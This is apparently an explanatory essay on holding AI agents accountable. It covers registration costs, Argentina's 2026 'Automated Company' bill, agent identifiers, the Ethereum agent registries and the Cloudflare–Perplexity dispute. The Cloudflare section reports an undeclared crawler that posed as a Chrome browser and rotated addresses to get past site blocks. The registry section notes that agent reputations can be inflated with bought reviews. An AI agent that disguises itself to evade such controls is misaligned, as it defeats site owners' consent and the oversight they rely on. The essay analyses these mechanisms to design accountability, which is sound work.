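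Registration would also favour large controllers if much of its cost is fixed. If fees and audits cost 500 a year, a controller with 100 merchants would spend half of its 1,000 in premiums on them. A controller with 10 merchants would earn only 100 in premiums, so it would stay out. Arbel and colleagues mention a lighter version that covers only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. That would spare many small firms, but merchants in other trades would get less protection.

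A compulsory registry also gives its operator considerable power. In the law merchant model, a trader could refuse to pay a corrupt judge and miss only one round of trade. A controller that cannot legally trade without a valid key would lose all its business for as long as the registry withheld the key. With future premiums of 9,000 at stake, it might pay a large bribe or give in to political pressure. A right to appeal to an independent court would weaken the threat only if the controller could keep trading during the appeal.

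Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mainly to criminals. Arbel and colleagues cite this argument and reply that registration would make misconduct by AIs easier to trace. This applies only to agents that register, so the reply depends on how hard it is for unregistered agents to buy computing power and find customers.

### Argentina's bill and the company with little to lose

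Argentina's government proposed companies of this kind in late May 2026, in a bill to reform company law. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes Article 14 of the bill, which defines an "Automated Company" as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no staff for its ordinary operation. The company would be liable with its own assets for any damage those algorithms or agents cause. In elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*, an official gives the example of an algorithm that writes news articles, which a newspaper could hire as a company.

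The bill would not make the AI itself a legal person, and the company's partners would still be people or other companies. But an opinion piece, Infobae's *Nueva ley de sociedades comerciales* (2026), raises the concern that such companies might own too little to cover their debts, leaving creditors nothing to seize except computers.

Suppose an owner founds a company with computers worth 20. The company's agent steals 60, and the owner pays that money out to himself before the victim sues. If the victim can reach only the company's assets, she recovers 20 and the owner is 40 better off, even though the court identified the right company and ruled correctly. If victims catch only 60% of thefts, deterring a theft of 60 requires the company to lose 100 each time it is caught.

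Arbel and colleagues also favour limited liability as a starting point, partly because it would encourage owners to register. They rely on courts to make an owner pay personally if he underfunded the company, mixed its money with his own or used it to hide fraud. These rules could recover the 60 in the example if the court can find the owner and he still has the money.

*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, criticises the Argentine bill for a different reason. The bill requires the word "Automatizada" in the company's name, but the article finds no registry, keys or disclosure of owners in it, so a victim may not know which company to sue. The government disputes part of this. According to El Cronista's *Sociedades con IA*, the inspector general of justice, Alejandro Ramírez, told Congress that the bill covers only companies whose partners or final beneficiaries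 are identified. That would help a victim who already knows the company's name, but she would still have to prove that the agent belonged to it.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to corporate personhood for AI more generally, warning that it would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues answer that AI agents are entering these systems anyway, and that credentials the state can revoke would restrain them. Revoking a company's credentials can stop its future dealings but cannot recover money that has already left.

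The bill met resistance in the Senate. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires, cited in iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, said the bill as submitted would have let AI agents sit on company boards. In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced changes to make humans responsible for these companies. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) described this as a retreat by the government.

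More than 30 organisations wrote to Bullrich in September asking her to remove the automated companies altogether. Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026) reports that they also wanted a human to authorise in advance every significant corporate act by an AI. They proposed that any future scheme include compulsory audits and insurance. C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* reported that the promised changes had still not appeared.

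Naming a responsible person helps only if that person has something to lose and some control over the agents. An owner could pay a man with no savings to sign the papers, and a theft would cost the owner no more than before. Requiring the signer to approve the agents' decisions in advance gives him real control, but it also slows the company down, and he may end up approving hundreds that he has not read.

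The government left the bill off its list of eleven matters for the extraordinary session of Congress in December 2026 (Ámbito, *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más*, 2026). Congress may consider only listed matters in such a session (El Litoral, *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira*, 2026), so it could not take up the bill that month.

### Identifiers and public registries

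Technical measures could provide part of this system without a new kind of company. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about the system. Someone dealing with the instance could check its safety certificates, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an accident. The paper compares this to aircraft, where an identifier can pick out one Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of the same type. A merchant with information about both the instance and its type can better judge whether to refuse the instance, the model or the controller.

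An identifier has little effect if an agent can leave it out and still find work. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) therefore treats identifiers as one part of a larger set of shared systems outside the agents. Some would tie actions to agents and their users, others would shape how agents deal with each other, and others would detect and repair harm. For example, a bank might accept payments only from agents with a verified user and be able to reverse a payment after a theft.

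ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, is more concrete. Gatta and colleagues describe its three registries, for identity, reputation and validation.

- The identity registry gives an agent a lasting public entry. It can show that two messages came from the same account, but a single controller can open many accounts. Owners can also transfer entries, so a cheat may be able to buy a name with a good record.
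- The reputation registry lets clients publish feedback. At the median cost of $0.055 per record given earlier, a controller could buy a new agent a thousand good reviews for $55.
- The validation registry records checks by third parties, who might for instance run a task again and compare the results. This suits a calculation better than a sale in a distant port, which nobody can repeat.

The proposal warns that fake accounts can inflate an agent's reputation. A principal can protect herself by counting only feedback from clients she already trusts, but she will then ignore honest complaints from newcomers.

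A related proposal from February 2026, ERC-8183, reduces what an agent can steal. The client pays in advance into an account that neither side controls, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator either releases the payment or refunds it. An agent that delivers nothing is therefore not paid. But the evaluator can cheat either side, and the arrangement does not protect other property the client has entrusted to the agent.

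### Cloudflare's sanction against Perplexity

Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites, so it can act for many principals at once. It keeps a list of *verified bots*, automated visitors that it has identified and that its customers can choose to let in. In August 2025, it removed Perplexity, an AI search company, from this list.

Cloudflare said customers had complained that Perplexity still visited their sites after they blocked its declared bots. To test this, Cloudflare set up new websites that search engines had not listed and whose instructions barred all bots. When its staff asked Perplexity about these sites, Perplexity gave them detailed information about the content. Cloudflare also reported an undeclared crawler that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept changing its network addresses. By Cloudflare's count, this crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with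 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared bots.

If this account is right, Perplexity was avoiding blocks by a kind of identity reset, and removing its declared bots from the verified list would not have stopped the hidden visits. Cloudflare therefore also added rules to detect and block the undeclared crawler. The removal penalised Perplexity as the controller, because its declared bots lost their verified status for what Cloudflare said its hidden ones had done.

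Perplexity denied the charge. It said Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it traffic from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers for many clients, and that it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. That would be at most 1.5% of the lower figure Cloudflare gave. This reply disputes the traffic count but does not explain how Perplexity could answer questions about test-website pages that bots were not supposed to read.

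Perplexity also argued that an agent which fetches a page because a user asked about it acts for that user, and should not count as a crawler that collects pages in bulk. The two companies disagreed about the rule as well as the facts, as merchants might disagree about whether an agent who sold too early had cheated. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in a similar dispute over a shopping agent. Amazon said the agent disguised itself as a human customer's browser, and Perplexity again argued that the agent had its user's permission.

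Cloudflare gathered the evidence, interpreted the rule and imposed the penalty, and it also sells tools for controlling bots. Its findings may still be correct, but Perplexity had no independent body to appeal to before losing its status. A mistake by Cloudflare could affect Perplexity's access to a large part of the web, far more than a mistake by a single website would.

We can estimate the value of an appeal with the earlier formula for false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 5%, a detection rate of 60% and a gain of 4 from cheating, an honest agent lost an average of 0.36 a season. If an appeal clears 80% of the honest agents flagged and 10% of the cheats, the false alarm rate falls to 1% and the detection rate to 54%. The penalty has to rise slightly, from 7.3 to 7.5, but an honest agent's average loss falls to about 0.08. If the appeal takes a year and the agent cannot work in the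 meantime, much of that benefit disappears.
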